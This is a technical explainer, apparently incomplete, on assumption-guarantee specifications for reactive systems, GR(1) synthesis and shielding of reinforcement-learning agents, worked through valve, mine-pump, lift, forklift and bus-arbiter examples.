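# Assumption-guarantee specifications for reactive systems and safety enforcement in learning agents

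## Reactive systems, temporal logic and reinforcement learning

A reactive system is a computer system that exchanges inputs and outputs with its environment for as long as it runs. Typical examples are hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, contrast them with programs that read an input, compute, and stop with an answer. One can check a sorting program by looking at the list it returns, but a reactive system has no final result, so its correctness depends on the whole sequence of its actions.

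Almost no controller can behave well if its environment may do anything at all, so specifications of reactive systems usually have two parts. The assumptions describe how the environment will behave, and the guarantees describe what the system must do if the assumptions hold. Computer scientists first used these pairs to reason about programs running in parallel, later to construct controllers automatically, and more recently to keep learning agents from taking dangerous actions.

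*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) works through the example of a valve controller for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, and water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and not at all while it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The ranges of the flow rates are assumptions, because the controller can't change them, and the limits on the water level and the valve are guarantees. If a fault in the mains pushed in 5 litres per second, the specification would no longer require anything of the controller.

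The controller receives an input, the water level, once a second and produces an output, the valve setting. Formal treatments represent both as propositions, statements such as "level < 100" or "open" that are true or false at each step. A trace is an infinite sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σᵢ records which input and output propositions are true at step i. A specification defines a set of allowed traces.

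### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for describing such sets. It takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→) and adds operators that refer to later steps of the trace.

| Operator | Meaning | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step. | X open: the valve is open one second from now. |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step. | G(level < 100): the tank never fills up. |
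| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step. | F(level > 50): at some point the tank is more than half full. |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that. | closed U (level < 10): the level does fall below 10, and the valve stays closed until then. |
| p W q (weak until) | As with U, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever. | closed W (level < 10): the valve stays closed at least as long as the level is 10 or more. |
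| GF p (infinitely often) | However far the trace has run, p will hold again. | GF open: the valve never closes for good. |

Larger requirements combine these operators. The rule that a closed valve stays closed for three seconds becomes G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed one second later, it is still closed in each of the two seconds after that. The order of the operators matters. GF open allows the valve to close any number of times, provided it always opens again, whereas FG open requires it to stay open permanently from some moment on, which could cause a flood with this tank.

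*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines two classes of property that recur throughout the subject. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. G(level < 100) is a safety property because once the level has reached 100, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. GF open is a liveness property because a valve that has been shut for a year may still open tomorrow and keep reopening after that. *Open Systems in TLA*, a paper on specifying components that interact with an environment, describes violations of liveness as "sins of omission", which happen at no particular instant.

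Many useful properties combine safety and liveness. The formula closed U (level < 10) is equivalent to the conjunction of closed W (level < 10), which is a safety property, and F(level < 10), which is a liveness property. Adding a deadline can change a property's class. For example, "the valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, but "the valve opens within ten seconds" is a safety property, because the failure can be detected with a clock after ten seconds. A runtime monitor can detect a safety violation when it occurs, but it can never establish by observation alone that a pure liveness property has failed, because there is always more of the trace to come.

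### Synthesis as a game

Verification checks a finished design against a specification, while synthesis starts from the specification alone and either constructs a system that meets it or establishes that no such system exists. The standard approach treats synthesis as a game of infinite length between the system and the environment. In each step, the environment picks the inputs, then the system sees them and picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. The environment is treated as an opponent, even if it isn't actually hostile, because a controller that can handle the worst behaviour the rules permit can also handle anything milder.

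A strategy is a rule that determines the system's output from the current state, the new input and, where necessary, a finite memory of the past. A strategy is winning from a state if every play that follows it from that state satisfies the specification, whatever inputs the environment chooses. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. A specification is realizable if, for every initial input the environment may choose, the system has a first output that puts the game in the winning region.

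The tank shows why the winning region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Suppose the level is 96 litres and the valve is closed. If the controller opens the valve, it must leave it open for three seconds. Up to 6 litres may flow in during that time while nobody draws any water, which would make the tank overflow. The level is still legal when the valve opens, but the controller can no longer guarantee that it will stay legal. Opening the valve at 93 litres is safe, since the level can reach 99 at most, so a winning controller never opens the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which up to 3 litres may leave, so it must not close the valve below 4 litres.

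Liveness requires a different kind of planning, as a small example in *Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory* (Thomas, 2008) shows. A machine receives one bit per step and must immediately output one. It must output 1 whenever it receives 1, never output two 0s in a row, and output infinitely many 0s if the input contains infinitely many 0s. A machine that always outputs 1 meets the first two requirements but fails the third. The solution is to answer 1 with 1 and to answer 0 with the opposite of the machine's previous output, which takes one bit of memory. The third requirement, written GF(in = 0) → GF(out = 0), has the form of an assumption followed by a guarantee. The GR(1) specifications discussed in the next section extend this form to several assumptions and guarantees.

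### Where these ideas came from

The logician Alonzo Church raised the synthesis problem in 1957 and returned to it in 1962. He asked for a procedure that takes a requirement on a circuit, written in a formal logic, and either finds a circuit that satisfies it or determines that none exists. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969, using the game between system and environment. Their solution worked in principle but was impractical. It translated formulas of a very expressive logic into automata, and the complexity of that translation is nonelementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it.

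Temporal logic originated separately, in philosophy. Arthur Prior developed a "tense logic" in the 1950s out of an interest in free will, omniscience and the truth of statements about the future. Astarte, in *Tense & temporality*, traces the idea's surprisingly indirect path into computing. Prior remarked in 1967 that a version with discrete steps would suit digital computers, but the idea's influence on computing came through Zohar Manna's work on proving that programs terminate and a 1974 paper by Rod Burstall. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, then applied temporal logic to programs that run in parallel. Pnueli objected that the existing theory of correctness covered only programs that finish, and ignored operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". He reduced correctness to two notions: invariance, a property that holds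 throughout the run, and eventuality, as when an operating system eventually grants each request.

Two-part specifications arose because it is hard to prove properties of one program while others run beside it. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, considered processes that communicate only by messages and gave each process a pair of assertions. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, explains that if the first assertion has held at every earlier point of the communication, the second holds up to and including the present one. A process can therefore break its guarantee only after its assumption has failed, and this delay later proved important for combining components.

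Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) addressed the harder case of programs that share memory and can change each other's variables during a computation. A "rely-condition" states what interference a program may assume from others, and a "guarantee-condition" limits the interference it may cause. Earlier methods proved each component correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not invalidate one another. Jones objected that failing this final check could undo work already based on the proofs. Including interference in the specification lets a programmer develop each component from its own specification alone. The method was initially narrow and did not handle deadlock, where programs wait for each other forever.

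Researchers began to synthesize systems from temporal logic specifications in the 1980s. According to the handbook chapter *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, the first attempts assumed a cooperative environment and looked for some behaviour that satisfies the formula. This test is too weak, because a formula can be satisfiable even when no system can guarantee it for every input. Pnueli's lecture slides *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) give the example of a system whose present output must match its future input. Some traces satisfy the formula, but the specification is unrealizable because the system would have to know its input in advance.

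In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner posed the synthesis problem against an adversarial environment and proved that its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. The other comes from making that automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to exactly one next state, as the game requires. At n = 5, 2^(2^n) already exceeds four billion. No general method can avoid the double exponential, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. Bloem and colleagues recall that the result gave synthesis a reputation as hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners. But the result concerns the worst case over all of LTL, and their own work on GR(1) exploits the fact that many practical specifications fit a fragment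 that can be solved much faster.

### Reinforcement learning and its penalties

Synthesis requires a specification of what the controller should achieve, which often nobody can write. In the tank example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designers do not know how, so they cannot compute an energy-efficient controller in advance. Reinforcement learning finds one by trial and error. At each step, the learning program, called the agent, observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward.

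The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states with an initial one, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The environment in this model draws its moves from a probability distribution, whereas in the synthesis game it may pick the worst move for the system every time.

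At the start the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to explore by taking actions to find out what they do. An agent that has never seen a tank overflow has no data to teach it that overflows are bad. Alshiekh and colleagues note that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only if someone supplies outside knowledge.

An obvious way to discourage unsafe actions is to give them a large negative reward, but this does not exclude them. During training, the agent may have to incur the penalty, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid it. After training, the penalty is still only one term in the return. Suppose that opening the valve late brings a gain of 1 but causes an overflow once in 2,000 times, and that the penalty for an overflow is 1,000. The expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the policy with the highest return opens the valve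 late. A larger penalty deters more risks, but a risk can still increase the expected return if the accident is rare enough. Discounting also weakens delayed penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 incurred 500 steps from now counts for less than 7 today. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even punishing the agent for each unsafe action it selects does not guarantee that such actions disappear from the final policy.

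*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield as a controller computed from a formal specification. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and overrides only those that would violate the specification. Its designers have to make assumptions about the environment. For example, if water could enter or leave a water tank at any rate, the environment could force a violation from every state, and no action would be safe.

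## Writing the assumptions and the guarantees

A specification starts with a list of variables, each marked as an input from the environment or an output of the system. A standard example is the controller of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Sensors report whether the water is high and whether the air contains methane, so highwater and methane are inputs. The only output is pump, the command to the motor.

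The division between inputs and outputs is sometimes less obvious. Bloem and colleagues specify a lift whose call buttons are inputs and whose position is an output. A real lift controller only sends commands to a motor, so treating the position as an output means assuming that the motor always carries them out. A designer who doubted this would make the position an input and add an explicit assumption about how it changes in response to the commands.

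### The GR(1) form

The designer then sorts the properties on each side into three kinds. Initial conditions restrict the first step. Step rules restrict how each step may follow the one before. Recurrence conditions, which the literature also calls justice conditions, must hold infinitely often and have the form GF J, where J contains no temporal operators. Specifications built from these pieces make up the fragment GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1:

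(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ GF Jᵉ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jᵉₘ) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ GF Jˢ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jˢₙ)

Here θ stands for the initial conditions, ρ for the step rules and each J for one recurrence condition. The superscript e marks the environment's side and s the system's. For the lift example, these parts are as follows, where bⱼ means "the button on floor j is lit" and fⱼ means "the lift is at floor j".

| | Assumptions | Guarantees |
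|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | No button is lit. | The lift is at floor 1. |
| Step rules | A lit button goes out once the lift is at its floor, and stays lit until then. | The lift is never at two floors at once, moves at most one floor per step, and goes up only if some button is lit. |
| Recurrence conditions | None. | GF(bⱼ → fⱼ) for every floor j, and GF(f₁ ∨ some button is lit). |

Together with the environment's step rule, GF(bⱼ → fⱼ) ensures that the lift answers every call. By itself, the formula only requires that, infinitely often, either the button on floor j is unlit or the lift is there. The step rule keeps a button lit until the lift comes, so an unanswered call would make bⱼ → fⱼ false at every later step and violate the formula. The last guarantee brings an idle lift back to floor 1.

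The environment moves first in each step, so assumptions about its steps can refer to the current inputs and outputs and to the next inputs, but not to the next outputs. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, a paper on robot controllers, explain that nobody can constrain the environment to react to a move the system has not yet made. For the water tank, a designer can therefore assume that the inflow stops one step after the valve closes, but not in the same step. The system's rules can also refer to the next outputs, because the system sees the new inputs before it responds.

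Many ordinary requirements don't have this form as first written. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer", G(request → F answer), nests one temporal operator inside another. To translate it, the designer adds an auxiliary variable called waiting, writes step rules that switch it on when a request comes without an answer and off when the answer comes, and then requires GF ¬waiting. *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, by Maoz and Ringert, automates this kind of translation for a well-known catalogue of 55 patterns common in industrial specifications. Their method turns each pattern into a small automaton and stores the automaton's current state in auxiliary variables. It works for 52 of the 55 patterns and needs at most three extra true-or-false variables for each use, though each one doubles the number of possible states.

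This form cannot express some properties, such as a list of several independent requirements of the kind "if p happens infinitely often, so does q". The restriction allows synthesis in time polynomial in the number of states, using an algorithm that the next section describes.

### The mine pump

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* gives the pump controller two assumptions and two guarantees, all of which are step rules. The operator Y means "at the previous step".

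| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | After two steps of pumping, the water is not high. |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never occur together. |
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step. |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, since running it could cause an explosion. |

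Without assumption 2, the environment can make highwater and methane both true at some step i. Guarantee 1 then requires pump to be true at step i + 1, while guarantee 2 requires it to be false. No controller can do both, so the specification is unrealizable. Assumption 2 ensures that at most one of these requirements applies at a time, so a very simple controller can meet them. It turns the pump off if there is methane, turns it on if the water is high, and otherwise leaves it off.

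This argument does not use Assumption 1. The guarantees concern only the pump, so they hold even if pumping does not lower the water. A designer could add a guarantee that the mine does not flood, but it would require an assumption about how pumping lowers the water.

The formulas also differ slightly from the plain-language requirement that the pump stay off whenever there is methane. Suppose the water is high at step 5, and at step 6 it has dropped but methane has appeared. Guarantee 1 then requires the pump to run at step 6 despite the methane, and guarantee 2 does not require it to be off until step 7. Synthesis does not detect this mismatch, because the specification is realizable. Removing the X from both guarantees fixes the mismatch if the real pump responds within a single step.

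### Plain and strict implication

The obvious way to read such a specification is as an implication that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. A system then violates the specification only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not.

| | Assumptions hold | Assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees hold | Specification met | Specification met |
| Guarantees fail | Specification violated | Specification met |

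*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the right-hand column permits. In one example, an air traffic system is designed under the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a controller that meets the plain implication may stop serving every plane. In another, a system must grant two kinds of request, but never both at once, under the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they arrive together even once, the controller may ignore every request from then on. A synthesis tool that optimizes for a small circuit may produce such a controller because doing nothing takes fewer gates.

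The plain implication also doesn't depend on which side breaks its rules first, because it is evaluated over the whole infinite trace. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with one input x and one output y. The assumptions are that x is true from the second step on and that x and y are equal infinitely often. The guarantees are that y equals x from the second step on and that y is false infinitely often. These guarantees contradict each other as long as x stays true. The specification is still realizable under the plain implication, because the controller can always set y to the opposite of x. This breaks the first guarantee at the second step, but it also ensures that x and y are never equal, so the second assumption fails and the implication holds.

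They therefore use a strict reading, which separates the initial conditions, the step rules and the recurrence conditions:

(θᵉ → θˢ) ∧ (θᵉ → G((Hρᵉ) → ρˢ)) ∧ ((θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ) → φ)

The operator H, for "historically", means "always so far, including now". The symbol φ stands for the implication between the recurrence conditions, (GF Jᵉ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jᵉₘ) → (GF Jˢ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jˢₙ). The three parts of the formula mean the following:

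- θᵉ → θˢ: if the environment starts correctly, the system must start correctly too, even if the environment misbehaves later.
- θᵉ → G((Hρᵉ) → ρˢ): the system must follow its step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own.
- (θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ) → φ: if the environment follows its step rules for ever and also meets its recurrence conditions, the system must meet its recurrence conditions.

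The example with x and y is unrealizable under this reading. While the environment keeps x true, the controller must keep y true, so y cannot be false infinitely often. The designer learns that the guarantees conflict, instead of receiving a controller that hides the problem. A second example shows that it matters which side fails first. The environment must increase a number at every step but can count only to 10, and the system must do the same but can count only to 5. The system wins under the plain implication, because the environment must eventually fail, but loses under the strict reading, because the system runs out of numbers first. If the two limits are swapped, the system wins under both.

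Every controller that meets the strict formula also meets the plain one, so the strict reading loses no correctness. How much it adds depends on which assumption fails. If a recurrence assumption fails, the system must still obey its initial conditions and step rules forever. This is valuable because no monitor can detect such a failure. But if the environment breaks a step rule, Hρᵉ is false from then on, and the controller has no further obligations. The strict reading therefore does not protect the planes once the 101st arrives. It also lets a controller avoid its recurrence guarantees by preventing the environment from meeting its recurrence assumptions, a problem discussed in a later section.

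### How strong an assumption should be

One property is weaker than another if it allows all the traces the other allows and some more. Weak assumptions are desirable because the guarantees then hold in more environments. If the assumptions are too weak, however, the environment can satisfy them and still force a violation of the guarantees, so no correct controller exists.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss an arbiter that shares a communication channel on a chip between two devices. The arbiter must eventually grant each device's request, must never grant both at once, and must grant nothing while an outside party has locked the channel. Without any assumption the task is impossible, since the outside party could keep the channel locked forever. The original specification assumes that the channel is never locked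 (G active), which is much stronger than necessary. It is enough to assume that the channel is always eventually unlocked again (GF active), because the arbiter can wait for those moments and serve the two devices in turn. The new controller therefore meets all the guarantees however often the channel is locked, whereas a single lock would have released the original controller from all of them.

Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose strong assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the environment. The resulting controller satisfies its specification but is unreliable in use.

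This happened in a case study by Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. Their robot had a sensor for detecting stations, two distance sensors for obstacles and cargo, an emergency button, two wheel motors and a lifting motor. It had to carry cargo between stations without running into anything. An early version of the specification contained the assumption

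G(turning → X clear),

that is, whenever the robot turns, the distance sensor reports a clear path at the next step. The engineers inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong with it. On the floor of the room, the robot drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped.

The first repair weakened the assumption to G(turning → F clear), meaning that turning eventually leads to a clear path. This was still too strong. When an obstacle blocked the robot, it turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to go away. This was sensible under the assumption, because one turn was enough to clear the path eventually, whatever the robot did next. Under the final version, if the robot backs up or turns, both distance sensors will eventually be clear unless it drives forward or stops. To benefit from this assumption, the robot has to keep turning or backing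 up until it is free.

The engineers also wanted the robot to leave a station only with cargo on its fork, but this made the specification unrealizable because a station might have no cargo within reach. They weakened the guarantee to let the robot leave empty. The alternative was to assume that the robot can always find cargo at a station, but they found it too complicated to describe each station's area and the robot's movement within it in GR(1).

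A designer can also build exceptions into a guarantee. The forklift's main goal was GF(drop ∨ emergency stop ∨ low obstacle), where "drop" means delivering cargo. The robot must keep delivering unless people keep pressing the emergency button or obstacles keep appearing. An assumption that these events happen only finitely often would have a similar effect, but the exception keeps the robot's other guarantees in force even if the events keep happening.

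### From the real world to propositions

A labelling function connects the propositions in a formula to the physical quantities that sensors measure and motors use, such as distances, gas concentrations and voltages. For a learning agent, *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* defines one function for states and another for actions. The state labelling function takes a state of the Markov decision process and returns the inputs that are true in it. In the mine, it might compare the measured water depth with a threshold to decide whether highwater is true. The action labelling function takes an action and returns the outputs that it makes true. If the agent can pump at half or full power, both actions have the label pump, so the specification does not distinguish between them.

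A controller can therefore make guarantees only about the labels. The mine's safety depends on highwater being true when the water really is high.

Maoz and Ringert's forklift robot failed when its sensor readings violated the specification's assumptions. One assumption was that the station sensor's reading does not change while the robot stands still. On one occasion the sensor falsely detected a station, and the robot stopped to unload. The next reading showed no station, which violated the assumption, and the robot went into an endless loop of stopping. On another occasion an obstacle lay almost exactly at the distance where the label changed, so the reading flickered between "obstacle" and "clear". The specification assumed at most two obstacles between stations, and the flicker counted as more. The robot then kept driving forward and no longer stopped at obstacles. These are real cases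 of the behavior described hypothetically in the air traffic example, where a controller gives up after an assumption fails.

These errors contradicted an assumption, so a monitor could have caught them. An error that is consistent with the assumptions is harder to detect. If a methane sensor is stuck at "no methane", the labels violate no assumption and every guarantee holds on the recorded trace, even though the pump is running in methane.

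The length of a step is part of the same translation. The first version of the forklift waited two seconds after each command so that the motors could finish, and its specification treated lifting as taking one step. When the engineers ran the same controller without the delay, the robot drove over cargo that it should already have lifted. A second version ran a cycle about every 50 milliseconds. It needed a new input to report that the lifting motor had finished, two more assumptions, and two more guarantees. Its readings were also less reliable because the robot took them while moving.

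### Drafting specifications by machine

Writing temporal logic takes training, so researchers have tried using language models to translate English into it. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 5,900 English sentences that describe 1,475 formulas. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right without examples and 69.0% with a few, and GPT-5.5 got 62.8% and 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered less.

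Other language models had paraphrased most of these sentences, and some paraphrases were faulty. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The review could not have lowered any score, because every model had already failed on the sentences it covered.

The task is harder when the model must also work out which propositions the words refer to. When Bayat and colleagues rewrote their sentences as instructions to a robot moving among coloured regions, Opus 4.7's score dropped to 48.4%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced an earlier benchmark, had already identified matching words to propositions as a weakness of existing translation systems.

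Formulas with valid grammar are much easier to produce than formulas with the correct meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combined a small open model, Mistral-7B, with a grammar checker and a search for similar examples. This raised the share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the correct meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reported that 93.7% of formulas were well formed and 27.8% had the correct meaning. The 27.8% is nearly twice the score of the best general-purpose model in the comparison, but those models date from 2024.

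*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports a test of whole specifications instead of single formulas. The researchers wrote English descriptions of 57 hardware specifications from the annual synthesis competition, choosing the largest version of each, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the descriptions into formal specifications. On average over three runs, about 9 drafts were provably equivalent to the reference and about 9 were provably different. About 13 still contained syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check ran out of time for 26. Some of the differences may not be mistakes, since the English can be ambiguous.

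The model then designed circuits from its own drafts. About 34 of the 57 circuits provably met the drafted specification, but only about 26 of those also provably met the reference. For the other eight, the proof shows only that the circuit meets a specification the model wrote itself. Designing circuits directly from the English worked about as well, with 32 meeting the reference compared with 30 designed from drafts. The draft is useful mainly because an engineer can read and correct it.

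Bayat and colleagues make this easier for people who don't read temporal logic. Their tool translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, so the wording follows the formula exactly. The user must confirm the English version before synthesis begins. This check can catch a bad translation, but not a false belief about the environment. The forklift's engineers, for example, would have confirmed a model's perfect translation of "turning clears the sensor" because they believed it.

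Another approach is to learn the specification from recorded behaviour. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for a GR(1) formula that separates good traces from bad ones. The user tells it which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Tools that ignore this distinction often produce unrealizable formulas, because they don't separate assumptions from guarantees, so the synthesized system must satisfy the whole formula whatever the inputs are. The new tool found a realizable formula for each of 60 hardware benchmarks within three minutes, while a general-purpose tool found formulas for 33, three of them unrealizable. Each search used 20 good and 20 bad traces, each six steps long with an ending that repeats forever. Many different formulas can fit so few examples, and they may give different results in situations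 the traces don't cover.

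## Testing whether any controller can meet the specification

We could show by hand that the mine pump's guarantees conflict when high water and methane occur together, but larger specifications need an algorithm. Bloem and colleagues describe one for GR(1) specifications. It computes the winning region of the game between system and environment, then checks whether the system can always start inside it.

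### The algorithm

The algorithm repeatedly applies one operation, the controllable predecessor Cpre, to sets of states. For a set S, Cpre(S) contains the states from which the system can force the next state into S. This means that for every next input the environment's step rules allow, the system's step rules allow some output that leads into S.

Step rules therefore need no separate treatment. Without the assumption that high water and methane never coincide, the pump's two guarantees leave the system no permitted next output in a state where both are true. That state is not in Cpre(S) even when S contains every state, so the algorithm discards it in its first pass. Later passes discard the states from which the environment can force the game into a discarded one, and in this example no state remains.

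Recurrence guarantees take more work. Consider a single guarantee GF Jˢ, and call the states where Jˢ holds goal states. The algorithm computes three sets, each inside the loop of the one before:

- Repeat contains the states from which the system can reach a goal state again and again. It starts with all states and shrinks. A goal state counts as a success only if it lies in Cpre(Repeat), so that the game can continue from there.
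- Reach contains the states from which the system can force such a success in finitely many steps, or else win by waiting. It starts empty and grows, each pass adding states that are one forced step further away. When it stops growing, it becomes the new value of Repeat, and the algorithm computes Reach again from the empty set.
- Wait brings in the assumptions. For an assumption GF Jᵉᵢ, it contains the states from which the system can either make progress or stay among states where Jᵉᵢ is false. If the game stays there for ever, the environment has broken its assumption and the system wins. Wait starts with all states and shrinks.

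The whole computation fits in one formula:

ν Repeat. μ Reach. ⋁ᵢ ν Wait. (Jˢ ∧ Cpre(Repeat)) ∨ Cpre(Reach) ∨ (¬Jᵉᵢ ∧ Cpre(Wait))

The symbol ν marks a greatest fixed point, which a program finds by starting with all states and removing some until nothing changes. The symbol μ marks a least fixed point, which it finds by starting with no states and adding some until nothing changes. The symbol ⋁ᵢ takes the union of the results for all the assumptions. The literature calls the three sets Z, Y and X.

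If there are several guarantees, each gets its own copy of Repeat. A goal state for guarantee j counts only if the system can continue from it into the copy for guarantee j + 1, or into the copy for the first guarantee if j is the last.

The intermediate sets can also be used to build the controller. It uses a counter to track which guarantee it is pursuing. At a goal state, it advances the counter. Elsewhere, it moves to a state closer to the goal, one that entered Reach in an earlier pass. If it cannot force such a move, it stays inside Wait until the environment meets its assumption.

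### A game with three states

Suppose a system shares a printer with other users. The input b means the printer is busy, and the output d means the system finishes a job. The system can finish a job only when the printer is free, which gives the rule G(d → ¬b), and it must finish jobs infinitely often, which gives the guarantee GF d. The rule excludes the state where b and d are both true, which leaves Busy (b true, d false), Idle (both false) and Done (b false, d true).

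The same moves are available from every state. If the environment makes b true, the next state is Busy. If it makes b false, the system chooses between Idle and Done. Cpre(S) therefore contains all three states if S includes Busy and at least one of the other two, and is empty otherwise.

Without an assumption, the Wait set plays no part, and the computation runs as follows.

| Repeat at the start of the pass | Cpre(Repeat) | Goal states that count | Reach | New Repeat |
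|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Busy, Idle, Done} | {Busy, Idle, Done} | {Done} | ∅, {Done}, {Done} | {Done} |
| {Done} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅, ∅ | ∅ |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅, ∅ | ∅ |

In the first pass, Reach cannot grow beyond Done, because the environment can always send the game to Busy instead. The second pass removes Done as well, because the system has completed one job there but can't force another. The winning region is empty, so the specification is unrealizable.

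With the added assumption GF ¬b, that the printer is free infinitely often, the system may wait only in Busy, the one state where ¬b is false. During the first pass of Repeat, Done is again the only goal state that counts, but Reach now grows to include every state.

| Reach at the start of the pass | Cpre(Reach) | Wait | New Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | {Busy, Idle, Done}, {Busy, Done}, {Busy, Done} | {Busy, Done} |
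| {Busy, Done} | {Busy, Idle, Done} | {Busy, Idle, Done}, unchanged | {Busy, Idle, Done} |
| {Busy, Idle, Done} | {Busy, Idle, Done} | {Busy, Idle, Done}, unchanged | {Busy, Idle, Done} |

Busy enters Reach first because the system can wait there. Either the printer stays busy forever, which breaks the assumption, or it becomes free and the system moves to Done. Idle is added one pass later, since the system can ensure that the next state from Idle is Busy or Done. Repeat keeps all three states, so the computation ends after one pass with every state winning. The controller completes a job at every step when the printer is free.

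### What the test costs

With m recurrence assumptions, n recurrence guarantees and N states, the algorithm takes O(mnN²) symbolic steps. Each symbolic step computes Cpre on a whole set of states, which the program stores in compressed form as a binary decision diagram. The bound has N² instead of the N³ expected from three nested loops because the program can start many of the fixed points from earlier approximations rather than from scratch.

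GR(1) avoids the doubly exponential running time of full temporal logic because its pieces already describe deterministic rules, so the program doesn't have to build a deterministic automaton from a formula. Each extra true-or-false variable can still double N, which quadruples the bound. The algorithm in this form needs a finite set of states; a later section discusses environments with infinitely many.

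### The AMBA bus arbiter

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an industrial design from the chip company ARM, a bus in its Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA). Up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, start transfers on the bus, and up to 16 "slaves" respond to them. An arbiter decides which master may use the bus next and whether others may interrupt it.

The arbiter's specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees, several of which expand into one formula per master. The assumptions are that all input signals are off at the start, that a master requests uninterruptible access only when it also requests the bus, that the slave is ready infinitely often, and that a master holding the bus for an uninterruptible transfer of unspecified length eventually withdraws its request. The guarantees include that a new access begins only when the slave is ready, that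 no access interrupts a locked transfer of four items, and that every master that keeps requesting the bus gets it. The researchers added this last requirement, which is not in ARM's standard, because without it the arbiter would not have to give any master the bus.

The arbiter's specification leaves out some features, such as longer fixed-length transfers and the option to split a transfer and continue it later. It also needed three new auxiliary signals to express when the arbiter makes a decision and when an access starts.

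| Masters | Synthesis time | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | About the same as a hand-written design |
| 2 | A few seconds | – |
| 10 | About 1.5 hours | About 100 times the hand-written design |
| 12 | 21 hours | – |

Computing the winning region took only a small fraction of these times, so testing realizability was much faster than building the controller. The program spent most of its time reordering decision diagrams to keep them small. The times were also erratic, with nine masters taking longer than ten, and the researchers did not know why. The hand-written circuit hardly grew with the number of masters, while the synthesized one grew rapidly and was too complicated for engineers to modify by hand.

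The arbiter worked with hand-written masters and slaves. It served the masters in turn, as expected of a controller that works through its guarantees in a cycle. The formal specification was short and readable enough for ARM's helpdesk to find errors in an early version. The way the researchers wrote the specification also affected speed. Adding one variable for the current master's request let them handle considerably larger cases, and other researchers later found a formulation that synthesizes more efficiently.

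### When the test fails

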